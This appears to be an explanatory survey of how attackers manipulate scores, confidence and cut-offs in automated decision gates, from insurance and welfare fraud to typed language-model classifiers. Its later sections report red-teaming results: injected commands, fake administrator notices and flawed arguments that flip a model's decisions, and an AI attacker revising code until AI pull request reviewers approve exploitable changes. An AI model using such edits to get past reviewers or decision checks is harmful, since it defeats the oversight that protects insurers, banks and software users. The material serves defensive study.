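# Adversarial manipulation of objectives and thresholds in AI decision pipelines

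## What is an automated decision gate, and which parts can be attacked?

An automated decision gate is a rule that compares a model's score with a threshold and triggers an action without human involvement. The score is the number the model gives a case, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, and the threshold is the score at which the action changes. Banks use these gates to block payments, online platforms to hide posts, and insurers to pay claims. Someone can change a gate's decision without persuading anybody, by altering either the score or the threshold enough to put the score on the other side.

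Research on this kind of manipulation draws on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people deliberately make models fail, and on a much older statistical literature about when to act on an uncertain judgement.

### The pipeline

A hypothetical insurer pays small motor claims automatically. The claimant supplies most of the input: a form, photographs, a repair invoice and a free-text description. The insurer's software adds the policy record. A model reads the input and returns a score p, the estimated probability that the claim is false. If p is below the threshold, the software pays the claim; otherwise, it blocks it.

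Some weeks later, the insurer receives feedback in the form of investigators' findings, customers' complaints and occasional confessions. It uses this feedback to retrain the model and reset the threshold. The feedback is skewed, because an honest customer whose claim was blocked will usually complain, while a false claim that was paid tends not to be recorded as false, since nobody looked at it again.

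All of these steps serve the objective, which is the quantity the insurer wants the system to maximise, including the cost it assigns to each kind of error. The objective determines the threshold, although no claim passes through the objective itself.

### Where the threshold comes from

The insurer can make two mistakes. It can block an honest claim, at a cost c_FP (FP for "false positive", since the fraud alarm went off wrongly), or pay a false one, at a cost c_FN ("false negative"). Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Then paying a claim with fraud probability p has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

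(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the rule:

block when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If blocking an honest claim costs 10 and paying a false one costs 90, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.10. A claim with p = 0.08 has an expected cost of 7.2 if the insurer pays it and 9.2 if the insurer blocks it, so the insurer pays. At p = 0.15, paying has an expected cost of 13.5 and blocking 8.5, so the insurer blocks the claim even though it is 85% likely to be honest, because paying a false claim costs nine times as much as blocking an honest one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 100 and 900 give the same result, and anyone who can shift the insurer's estimate of that ratio can shift the threshold.

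Engineers call it a fail-open error when the gate allows what it should block, such as paying the false claim. Blocking the honest claim is a fail-closed error. A fraudster wants a fail-open error, while a competitor or a vandal may be content with a fail-closed one.

### Confidence and calibration

The rule works only if p is calibrated. For example, about one in ten of the claims that the model scores at 0.10 must be false.

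Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. A claim with p = 0.03 gets the answer "honest" at a confidence of 0.97. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated model, 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst groups predictions by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

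Suppose the insurer checks 100 old claims. On 60 of them, the model had an average confidence of 0.95 and got 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.05. On the other 40, it had an average confidence of 0.70 and got 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

In practice, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much wider where a threshold might be set. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, to assign public test messages from bank customers to one of 77 intents. With no attack involved, answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those at 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. A developer who set the cut-off at 0.6 might expect at least 60% of the borderline answers to be right,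 but more than half were wrong.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular kinds of case. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on models like Jev. In one of them, on detecting alignment failures, the ECE was 0.047 over the pooled data, but the median across the separate benchmarks was 0.168. The model's average probability differed from the true failure rate on each benchmark, and these errors partly cancelled when the researchers pooled the data. In the same way, an insurer's model might overrate fraud in windscreen claims, underrate it in theft claims, and still pass its annual check. A fraudster would then have a better chance of success with a false theft claim.

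Good calibration does not make a gate useful either. A model that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer and is right nine times in ten has an ECE of zero, but no threshold on its confidence can separate its good answers from its bad ones. A gate depends on how confidence ranks answers, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) argues that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

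### Leaving some cases to a person

Most firms let their software send a case to a reviewer instead of deciding it. Statisticians call this the reject option and usually trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*.

The same arithmetic shows when to use human review. If a review costs 5 and reviewers are always right (a generous assumption), the insurer should pay automatically only when 90 × p is below 5, so for p under about 0.056. It should block automatically only when 10 × (1 − p) is below 5, so for p above 0.5. Everything in between goes to a person. At the old threshold of p = 0.10, paying and blocking both have an expected cost of 9, so review is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. With review at 5, paying automatically requires more than 94% confidence, while blocking requires just over 50%.

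A confidence gate acts on confident answers and leaves the others to a reviewer. Vendors tend to suggest higher cut-offs where errors do more harm, though the match is rough. *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, documentation from the classifier vendor Nyckel, recommends accepting answers automatically from 0.95 upwards for actions on fraud and from 0.85 for routing support tickets. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking example from TypeSafe, the maker of Jev, in which the software defers below a confidence of 0.5 and approves a transfer above 0.9. Another TypeSafe example has a single cut-off of 0.8. A single cut-off is simple to maintain, but by using one the insurer would be treating a wrong payment and a wrong refusal as equally bad.

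Two measures describe how such a gate performs. Coverage is the share of cases it handles automatically, and selective risk is the share of those automatically handled cases that it gets wrong. If the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, settles 800 by software and gets 16 of the 800 wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. Multiplying them gives 1.6%, the share of all claims that end in a wrong automatic action. Neither measure shows whether a mistake blocked an honest claim or paid a false one. If 12 of the 16 mistakes blocked honest claims and 4 paid false ones, the 12 cost 120 in total and the 4 cost 360. An attacker could replace several of the cheaper mistakes with more expensive ones without changing selective risk.

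### Typed decision models

Until recently, a gate of this sort needed either a classifier trained for the purpose or a language model whose written answer the software had to parse. A third option, the typed decision model, arrived in 2026. It is a language model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October, and Google followed on 11 November with a service that *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) describes as offering fast, calibrated decisions.

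A developer sends the model a "state", meaning the content to judge, and one or more questions with their permitted answers. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev takes three types of question. The first asks whether a statement is true and returns a single number between 0 and 1. The second asks for a choice from a list and returns a probability for each option, along with a confidence. The third asks for a score on a rubric and returns a probability for each level, also with a confidence. Willison (2026), who built software for both Jev and OpenAI's service, notes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that OpenAI's has the same three types. The insurer might ask whether the invoice matches the photographs, which of four departments should handle the claim, and how suspicious the story is on a scale from 0 to 3.

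The scale's answer is an average, which Hu and colleagues define as the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 on levels 0 to 3, the answer is 1.9. A gate that blocks at 2 would let this claim through, although the model assigns a 70% probability to levels 2 and 3 combined.

An ordinary language model can also supply probabilities, but less conveniently. It builds text from tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that these products can add up to less than one across the permitted answers, because some probability goes to other text. A typed model spreads all its probability over the permitted answers. Jev's internals are secret, but some of the open models that Tang and Zheng describe take a language model's probabilities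 for the permitted answer tokens and rescale them to add up to one.

Training also differs. Neither next-token prediction nor learning from human preferences requires a model's stated probability to match how often its answer is right. Makers of typed models name calibration as a goal, and some train with a penalty that is smallest, on average, when the model reports the true frequency. Two of the open models use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If an answer is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting certainty gives 0.30. However, the penalty applies only to cases in the training data, and a claim written to mislead the model may not resemble any of them.

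In the product announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) describes the product's use as "smart if-statements", meaning fuzzy rules that sort, route or score where hand-written logic is too brittle. Almeida argues that a model that succeeds 95% of the time cannot automate a task unless it also flags the other 5%. In a refund example from the company, which AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) recounts, the model only estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund. Ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

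In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an executive at Box, a document-storage company and early adopter, describes using OpenAI's service to sort business documents, with lower-confidence cases going to reviewers. On 30 certificate-of-insurance cases, the service chose how to route each case about five times faster than OpenAI's ordinary interface, with the same accuracy. This is good evidence about speed but very little evidence about error, since even a perfect record on 30 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

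Developers like the format because the number arrives in the same field every time, the options are exactly the ones they listed, and a gate takes one line of code. It is also cheap. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens, and Google's model can take 1,000 questions about one input in a single request, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches an API that quickly scores yes/no, multiple-choice and rubric questions* (2026). To train a fraud classifier, the insurer had to collect past claims with known outcomes, which it could also use to test the scores and choose a threshold. With a typed model it can skip collecting those claims, but then it has no data for testing the scores or choosing a threshold. Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true in the sense that it can't return an option outside the list. It can still choose the wrong option, and the insurer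 can't see the mistake by looking at the output.

### What an attacker can reach

An attacker can corrupt four parts of an automated decision gate: the score, the confidence, the threshold and the objective. What the attacker can do to each depends on their access, and every customer has the weakest form of access.

| Access | Score | Confidence | Threshold | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing part of the input | A note or invoice lowers the fraud probability | The same text lifts a wrong answer over the cut-off, or drops a right one below it | Out of direct reach | Exposed if the model follows instructions it finds in the claim |
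| Querying the model or the service | Shows which edits move the score | Shows how much confidence an edit adds or removes | Outcomes of test claims reveal where it sits | Little effect |
| Supplying data or feedback | False labels distort the next version of the model | False labels distort recalibration | Moves if the insurer resets it from recent cases | Moves if the insurer estimates costs from reported losses |
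| Changing settings | A new question or model changes every score | A new formula rescales it | The attacker types in another number | The attacker types in other costs |

Evasion means changing an input at the time of decision. Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback behind a model, threshold or objective. Evasion affects the claims the attacker submits, while poisoning can affect everyone's claims and lasts until someone notices. The bottom row of the table describes ordinary computer intrusion or insider work, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

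For typed models, the best-studied attacker access combines the top row of the table with querying. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the model's probabilities, query it repeatedly and write part of the state, such as a note attached to an insurance claim. A stronger attacker can also write text inside the question, such as the descriptions of the options, which can happen when a service builds its list of options from material that outsiders supply. Under these conditions, their attacks turned 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. They did not include training-time attacks or a compromised service, so that figure does not apply to the lower half of the table.

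The same researchers distinguish two aims an attacker may have, and the distinction matters for almost every defence. The first is to cause a wrong automatic action, such as the software paying a false claim that no person reads. The second is to overload the reviewers by lowering the software's confidence in correct answers, so that people have to review cases the software would have settled.

The fraudster needs the system to give a wrong answer with high confidence, while the saboteur needs it to give right answers with low confidence. The saboteur's aim may be easier to achieve, because it only requires lowering the system's confidence. *How confidence scoring and thresholds keep insurance AI in check*, from the insurance software vendor Roots, lists illegible scans and conflicting information among the ordinary reasons for sending a document to human review, and treats such referrals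 as evidence that the system is working as designed. That is true when customers are honest, but a dishonest customer can deliberately submit a bad scan to trigger a review.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers can handle 250 claims a day and normally receive 200. If coverage falls from 80% to 70%, they receive 300, and the backlog grows by 50 claims a day even if the software makes no wrong payments. Raising the confidence cut-off, the obvious response to fraud, makes the backlog longer.

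## Why does a fixed cut-off invite manipulation, and does hiding it help?

A fixed cut-off turns a small difference in score into a large difference in outcome. At the insurer's threshold of 0.10, a claim for 5,000 that scores 0.101 gets nothing, while one that scores 0.099 gets the full 5,000. The first claimant could gain the whole payment by lowering the score by 0.002, though the same reduction from a score of 0.60 would gain nothing. If the insurer paid in proportion to the score instead, a change of 0.002 would be worth about 10, and hardly anyone would bother. But few businesses can pay that way, because claims are either valid or invalid.

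### A game in which the designer moves first

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" sees the rule and may then alter their own details, which takes money or effort. Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original details, and Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much money or effort. Because Jury moves first, its best rule is the one that works best after everyone has reacted to it, which may not be the rule that best fits past data. The paper's example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school selected pupils on that basis, parents would soon collect books that nobody reads.

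A person below the cut-off will manipulate their score if reaching the cut-off costs less than passing it is worth. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 60 or more out of 100. Approval is worth 1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 50 to obtain, perhaps by padding an income figure. Since 1,000 / 50 = 20, anyone less than 20 points short will pay to reach 60. An applicant at 45 spends 750 and gains 250 overall, while an applicant at 35 would have to spend 1,250 and so doesn't try.

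The lender can respond by raising the cut-off to 80. Only applicants with a true score above 60 then find it worth reaching the cut-off, so the lender approves the people it originally wanted. But if there are ten applicants for every point on the scale, 200 of them have true scores between 60 and 80. They used to qualify without spending anything, and now they need an average of ten extra points each, at a total cost of 100,000, without becoming better borrowers. If half of them refuse to pad their figures, the lender turns away 100 good applicants, and an honest person at 75 can be rejected while someone at 62 who cheats is approved.

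Costs also vary between people. A professional who forges documents in bulk might pay only 10 per point, which makes almost any gap on a 100-point scale worth closing. Raising the cut-off barely affects that person but excludes more of the honest applicants.

Finding the best rule is easy in this example because there is one score and a known price per point. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broader class of costs, in which each set of details has its own price regardless of how a person reached it. They also prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every case unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, which no small change would improve. These are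 worst-case results, and a lender can often do well without the best rule.

A bigger practical difficulty is that the lender doesn't know how much applicants would have to spend or give up to manipulate the system. Hardt and colleagues tested this on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malware, for example, is a large loss because it defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the estimates were well off and there was only a little gaming. However, the researchers simulated the gaming with their own model of spammers, and real spammers may find changes that the estimates didn't cover.

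### Why calibration fails under selection

Manipulation can also make a calibrated score wrong without anyone changing the model. Suppose the insurer's top band holds 1,000 claims that the model rates 95% likely to be valid, and 950 of them are. Fraudsters work out what such claims look like and submit 200 false ones that land in the same band. Now only 950 of the 1,200 claims in the band are valid, or 79%, but the model still rates them 95% likely to be valid. It scores honest claims as before, but the fraudsters have changed the mix of claims in the band.

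When the honest share of the band falls from 95% to 79%, losses rise fivefold, from 4,500 to 22,500, at the earlier cost of 90 for each false payment. Blocking the entire band would cost 9,500, at 10 for each honest claimant. An insurer that followed its own cost rule would therefore have to block 950 honest people once it received 56 false claims beyond the original 50.

A threshold derived from calibrated probabilities depends on the same sort of people continuing to send the same sort of claims, and a known cut-off gives some of them a reason to change what they send. Testing the model on last year's claims wouldn't reveal this problem, because those claims were sent before the manipulation began.

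### Scores that bunch at a known cut-off

If people manipulate their way across a cut-off, there should be too many cases just on the winning side and too few just on the losing side. Economists call this bunching, and one of the largest examples comes from Colombia. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor families for a census and scored them from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010) examined about 18 million individual records from this census in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*.

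Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. A change in the economy is an unlikely explanation, since separate household surveys, which nobody had a reason to falsify, showed a smooth spread of scores. The researchers also recalculated the scores from the questionnaire answers, and most matched the recorded ones. Whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers and let the official software calculate the score, so an audit of the software would have found nothing wrong.

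Camacho and Conover searched for suspicious records by looking for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in a 1993 national survey. In one municipality, officials had recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. The figure of 415,000 depends on how much repetition the researchers treated as suspicious, so it doesn't measure total fraud, but the concentration of scores below 47 is harder to explain without manipulation. The drop at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the theory that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

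In Colombia the evidence points mainly to officials manipulating scores, but in the country of Georgia the applicants did so themselves. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) examines a programme there that pays poor households according to a score, with an especially large cut in benefits above 65,000. Households' first scores were distributed smoothly around that point, but their final scores bunched just below it because households could ask for a second assessment. About 10% of households just below the cut-off asked for one, compared with about 30% just above it. Reassessments started by the agency showed no such jump.

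Households that asked for another assessment became less likely to report livestock, which they could sell or hide before the inspector came. Their reported land and buildings didn't change. The researchers put the cost at 25% of the initial spending on the households they studied. Some of these requests must have been fair, since a household wrongly placed just above the line also has the most to gain from an appeal. But people near the cut-off tried again and changed whatever was easiest to change, which closely matches the theory.

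### Staying just under an alarm limit

Some attackers never need to cross a threshold. If the insurer investigates only invoices that exceed the expected price by 50, a garage can add 40 to every invoice indefinitely. Engineers have measured such attacks most carefully in industrial control, where software predicts each sensor reading and compares it with the reading it receives, raising an alarm if the two differ too much. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) finds that the fixed alarm rules common in industry give little or no protection, because an attacker can report normal readings while the real process drifts into danger.

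The usual response is a cumulative test, which keeps a running total of the deviations:

new total = max(0, old total + deviation − allowance).

A cumulative test subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise from each deviation, adds the rest to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Suppose a single-reading test tolerates deviations of up to 8, and a cumulative test has an allowance of 2 and a limit of 10. An attacker who shifts every reading by 7 never triggers the single-reading test. The cumulative test's total goes 5, 10, 15, so it raises an alarm on the third reading. Ignoring noise, the most an attacker can add over 100 readings without being detected is 800 under the single-reading test and 210 under the cumulative test.

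Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tried both tests on a room-sized water-treatment plant. They assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the limit. Such an attacker always stays undetected, so the detection rate would always be zero. They therefore measured how much damage the attacker could do per unit of time and compared it with how often each test raised a false alarm.

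In one experiment, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting that the water was rising more slowly than it was. With the single-reading test, the operators could prevent an overflow only by setting the limit so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. It also did better on data from a large working water system in the United States. Even with the cumulative test, however, the attacker in another experiment could drive the water's acidity to a level that damages equipment, and a better model of the process only lengthened the time needed from under three minutes to over five.

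The cumulative test's advantage can be modest. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) set both tests to a false-alarm rate of 2% in a simulated chemical reactor. The upper bound on lasting damage was 1.28 times as high under the single-reading test as under the cumulative test. They also point out that to exploit the cumulative test fully, an attacker has to know the current running total, which the system never transmits. A fixed cut-off is much easier to exploit, because an attacker who learns it once can keep using it.

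An insurer could keep a running total for each garage or bank account. It would have to base the allowance on what honest garages charge, or an honest but expensive garage would eventually trigger an investigation. It would also need to tie the total to something hard to replace, since a fraudster who can open a new account starts again from zero.

### Hiding or blurring the cut-off

One defence is to keep the cut-off secret. In Colombia, the drop at 47 appeared only after officials received the formula, so secrecy may have delayed that form of cheating. But Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't robust, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. In some fields, regulation also requires the rule to be public.

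An attacker can learn a cut-off from a system's decisions in very few attempts. Suppose the cut-off lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the attacker can submit cases with any score they like. They try 0.5, and the answer rules out half the range. They then try the middle of what remains, and repeat. After seven yes-or-no answers, the remaining range is only 1 / 2⁷, or about 0.008, wide. Real attackers control the input rather than the score, so they usually need more attempts. A later section gives measured counts for typed decision models.

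Limiting the number of attempts slows an attacker's search for the cut-off. Felipe Almeida, in an article for the digital bank Nubank, suggests allowing a customer one insurance application a month, or delaying a mortgage decision by some hours even when it is ready. At one attempt a month, seven answers take seven months. But an attacker with seven accounts can use them one after another without waiting, and one with 99 accounts can test every hundredth of the scale at once. The limit works only as well as the business can detect accounts held by the same person, and Almeida warns that it also inconveniences honest people.

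A service can also round the scores it shows users. If it shows only one decimal place, an attacker can't tell whether a small edit moved the score from 0.81 to 0.83. This makes useful edits harder to find, but the attacker still learns from each decision whether the score passed. The service should round only the displayed score, not the one it compares with the cut-off. If it rounds before comparing, a cut-off of 0.9 effectively becomes 0.85.

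Randomising the cut-off weakens the incentive to manipulate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, note that earlier work found that random rules reduce the advantage of manipulating. Suppose the lender draws a new cut-off for each applicant, anywhere between 40 and 80 with equal chance. One extra point now raises the chance of approval by 1/40, which is worth 25 but costs 50, so nobody gains by padding their figures. In this example, the range must be at least 20 points wide to remove the gain, which is the value of approval (1,000) divided by the cost of each point (50).

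A random cut-off leaves the outcome to chance for everyone in the range. An honest applicant at 65 faces a 37.5% chance of rejection, and an unqualified one at 55 has a 37.5% chance of approval. If the lender draws a new cut-off for each attempt, the applicant at 55 has about a 90% chance of being approved at least once in five tries, so the lender needs to draw once per person and reuse that cut-off. Only a range covering the whole scale would deter the forger who pays 10 per point.

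### Audits and monitoring

An audit lets the lender make lying more expensive without raising the cut-off for everyone. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the cost of faking a detail rises by the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the applicant loses if caught. Suppose an applicant who is caught loses a loan worth 1,000 and pays a 1,000 fine. If the lender catches a quarter of those who lie, the expected loss is 0.25 × 2,000 = 500. That leaves 500 of the loan's value to spend on closing the gap, so cheating is worthwhile only for people less than 10 points short, instead of 20. If the lender catches half, the expected loss equals the value of the loan, so cheating is worthwhile for nobody.

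The paper's own example also shows that a higher chance of detection can lead an applicant to earn a real qualification instead of lying. Faking an income figure reduces the applicant's payoff by 0.3, faking a statement of assets by 0.2, and earning the qualification by 0.6. Approval adds 1, and getting caught subtracts 2 in all. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected reductions from the two lies are 0.4 and 0.3, so the applicant lies about assets. At 40%, they are 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the qualification.

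More auditing isn't always better, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that overall welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter cheating. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while society is better off with more checks and milder penalties. Fines also have no effect on fraudsters the firm can't identify.

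Concentrating audits on cases just above the cut-off, where bunching appears, can fail because liars can report higher scores to avoid them. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) shows this with a model in which people can report anything and risk only an audit. The best policy in this model is to choose whom to audit at random, with equal probability, from everyone who could have gained by lying, and to skip those who would have qualified on any plausible set of true answers. When each extra point costs money, liars have some reason to stay near the line, but at 50 per point, an extra five points to avoid an audit costs only 250.

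Monitoring for bunching has the same weakness. It would have picked up the drop at 47 in Colombia, but the 45,000 people with a score of 31 were far from the cut-off, and only a search for repeated answers found them. Monitoring also can't identify individual cases. An insurer that normally sees 100 claims just under a limit and now sees 160 can tell that about 60 are suspect, but not which ones. Felipe Almeida recommends watching business decisions as well as scores, such as with an alert when the share of card purchases that the bank refuses over six hours falls more than 20% below the previous week's level. This can catch a sudden wave of fraud, though a patient attacker can avoid triggering it too.

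### What an explanation gives away

Many gates explain their refusals, and attackers can use the explanations that honest users need. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these explanations help an attacker. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and many companies now have an AI agent check these changes before accepting them. The researchers took 159 publicly known security flaws that developers had already fixed, and had an AI attacker try to get each one approved again. The attacker had up to five rounds with the reviewer and could repair whatever the reviewer objected to, as long as the code remained exploitable. An attack counted as successful only if a working exploit still ran on the approved code.

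| What the attacker learned from a refusal | Successful attacks out of 159 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict only | 19 | 11.9% |
| The verdict and the location of the problem | 25 | 15.7% |
| The verdict, the location and an explanation | 33 | 20.8% |

With full feedback, the attacker succeeded in every case where it succeeded with the verdict alone, and in 14 more. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, though neither of the two smaller steps was statistically significant on its own. Hiding the location and explanation therefore prevented about two fifths of the successes. It couldn't prevent them all because an attacker who learns only that a change failed can still try another. With full feedback, 10 of the 33 successes came in the first round, before the attacker had received any feedback. By the second round there were 22, so a limit of two attempts would have stopped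 only a third of the 33.

The attacks worked because the reviewer took a fix for the problem it had raised as evidence that the code was safe. In one case, the attacker fixed the check that the reviewer had criticised, but the same protected files could still be reached by another route. Attacks that only tried to persuade the reviewer with text did worse. The best of them succeeded 8.2% of the time against the main reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, and 1.3% of the time against GPT-5.5. The code-changing attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against GPT-5.5. When the attacker could change the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, its success rate against Sonnet 5 rose to 44.0%.

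Gong and colleagues then ran stronger reviewers against the 33 attacks that had succeeded, again with five rounds and full feedback.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught out of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0 | $12 |
| Ordinary review with a more expensive model, Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Review with an automatic code scanner | 20 | $50 |
| Full re-check of every change in each round | 22 | $53 |
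| Check that the revision removes the underlying flaw | 23 | $52 |
| Review with a working exploit supplied | 29 | $73 |

Checking for the underlying flaw cost about $1.60 per pull request, compared with $0.36 for ordinary review, and caught more attacks than a more expensive model did. Four attacks still got through in the last row, which is an ideal case because a real reviewer rarely has an exploit for an unreported flaw.

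The table probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The ordinary reviewer scores zero because the researchers selected the attacks that had beaten it. They didn't run it again, and since these models vary from run to run, it might have caught a few the second time. All six reviewers approved all 33 of the developers' genuine fixes, but 33 fixes are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

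Gong and colleagues advise giving full feedback on ordinary problems and withholding locations and explanations once a security issue appears. They tested fixed levels of feedback, so they didn't measure how well this mixed policy would work. It would also give honest developers less help fixing their code. In an earlier study that they cite, AI coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had rightly rejected. The agents fixed the problem 8% of the time when given only the verdict and 21% of the time when given an explanation.

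## How do attackers push a score past the threshold?

Attackers push a score past the threshold by editing the part of the input they control and watching how the score changes. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a bank customer who asks to send $25,000 to a new recipient. The bank's software combines the request with the account history, recent transactions and fraud signals, then sends it all to the model, Jev, with the question of whether to approve the transfer. The customer can't change the bank's records or the question, and may not know what the records contain, but does write the request.

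Suppose a false insurance claim has a fraud score of 0.40, and the insurer pays claims that score below 0.10. The claimant adds a sentence to the description, and the score falls to 0.37. Another sentence raises it to 0.46, so the claimant removes it, keeps the first and tries another. The claim is blocked each time, so the claimant can tell which edit helped only by seeing the score.

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the score helps an attacker by running two versions of a search against Jev on the same 140 decisions. The search succeeded 7.1 percentage points more often when it could rank attempts by the probability of the wrong answer than when it could see only whether the answer had changed. In a test with 508 decisions, the full search changed 61.4% of Jev's correct answers, while generating fresh attempts without refining earlier ones still changed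 48.0%.

Evasion is much older than typed decision models. In the late 1990s, Messod Beneish published the M-score, a formula that flags companies likely to be manipulating their accounts. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Kukla and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still among the most widely used fraud models. Any company can calculate its own score before filing. For text, *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) traces evasion back to 2017, when Jia and Liang misled reading-comprehension models by adding distracting sentences to passages. Later researchers used only a text classifier's outputs to search for small word changes that fooled it. Others searched for short phrases that worked on many inputs.

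### Twelve kinds of edit

JevAdvBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, compares twelve kinds of edit on the same model. It has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including customer support, content moderation and checks on the actions of AI agents. For most kinds of edit, another language model proposed changes and used Jev's responses to guide its next proposals until one worked or the attempts ran out.

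An edit that adds a relevant fact to a claim may change the right decision, so a changed answer isn't always wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore used language models to check whether the original answer still held after each edit, and kept 5,586 of 7,802 edited questions. The check made the most difference for "near-miss" options, which are meant to be wrong but differ from a correct option in a single detail. Adding them seemed to fool Jev 38.4% of the time, but the rate fell to 8.3% after the check, mostly because many of the new options were also correct.

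The researchers attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three answers to the edited question were wrong. Because Jev can answer identical requests differently, they also measured how often it erred on unedited questions, and found that 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong. If these errors were independent, two would occur in three calls less than once in 100,000 times, so random variation can't explain the results.

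| Edit | Correct decisions changed | Median attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Changing characters inside words | 24.1% | 578 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 8.0% | 18 |
| Adding irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 |
| Adding someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 24 |
| Adding a flawed argument | 77.2% | 24 |
| Adding a direct command | 92.0% | 24 |
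| Adding a fake notice from an administrator | 86.1% | 24 |
| Adding a command to an option's description | 21.1% | 20 |
| Reordering the options | 2.4% | 24 |
| Reordering the evidence | 72.0% | 107 |
| Adding near-miss options | 8.3% | 8 |

Across all twelve kinds of edit, the attack success rate was 46.3%. At least one kind of edit worked on 91.5% of the questions Jev had answered correctly. Rewording the existing text had little effect, while adding text that favoured a wrong answer usually worked. The high figure for reordering evidence comes from only 25 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 33% to 100%.

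Much of the attackers' success came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 465 combinations of question and edit type, the first proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time and the full search succeeded 43.2% of the time. For arguments and commands, the typical successful search needed only 24 attempts. A service that let outsiders submit a few dozen versions of a request would give them enough attempts for many of these attacks.

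The 46.3% rate depends on an imperfect check that the edits hadn't changed the right answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 50 of the edits separately, it agreed with the check's strictest stage 74% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. If every edit the check removed counts as a failed attack, the overall rate falls to 32.3%. Most of the reference answers were also Jev's own stable answers, but this is a smaller concern because three language-model agents that couldn't see those answers agreed with 584 of 591 of them.

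### Why arguments escape filters

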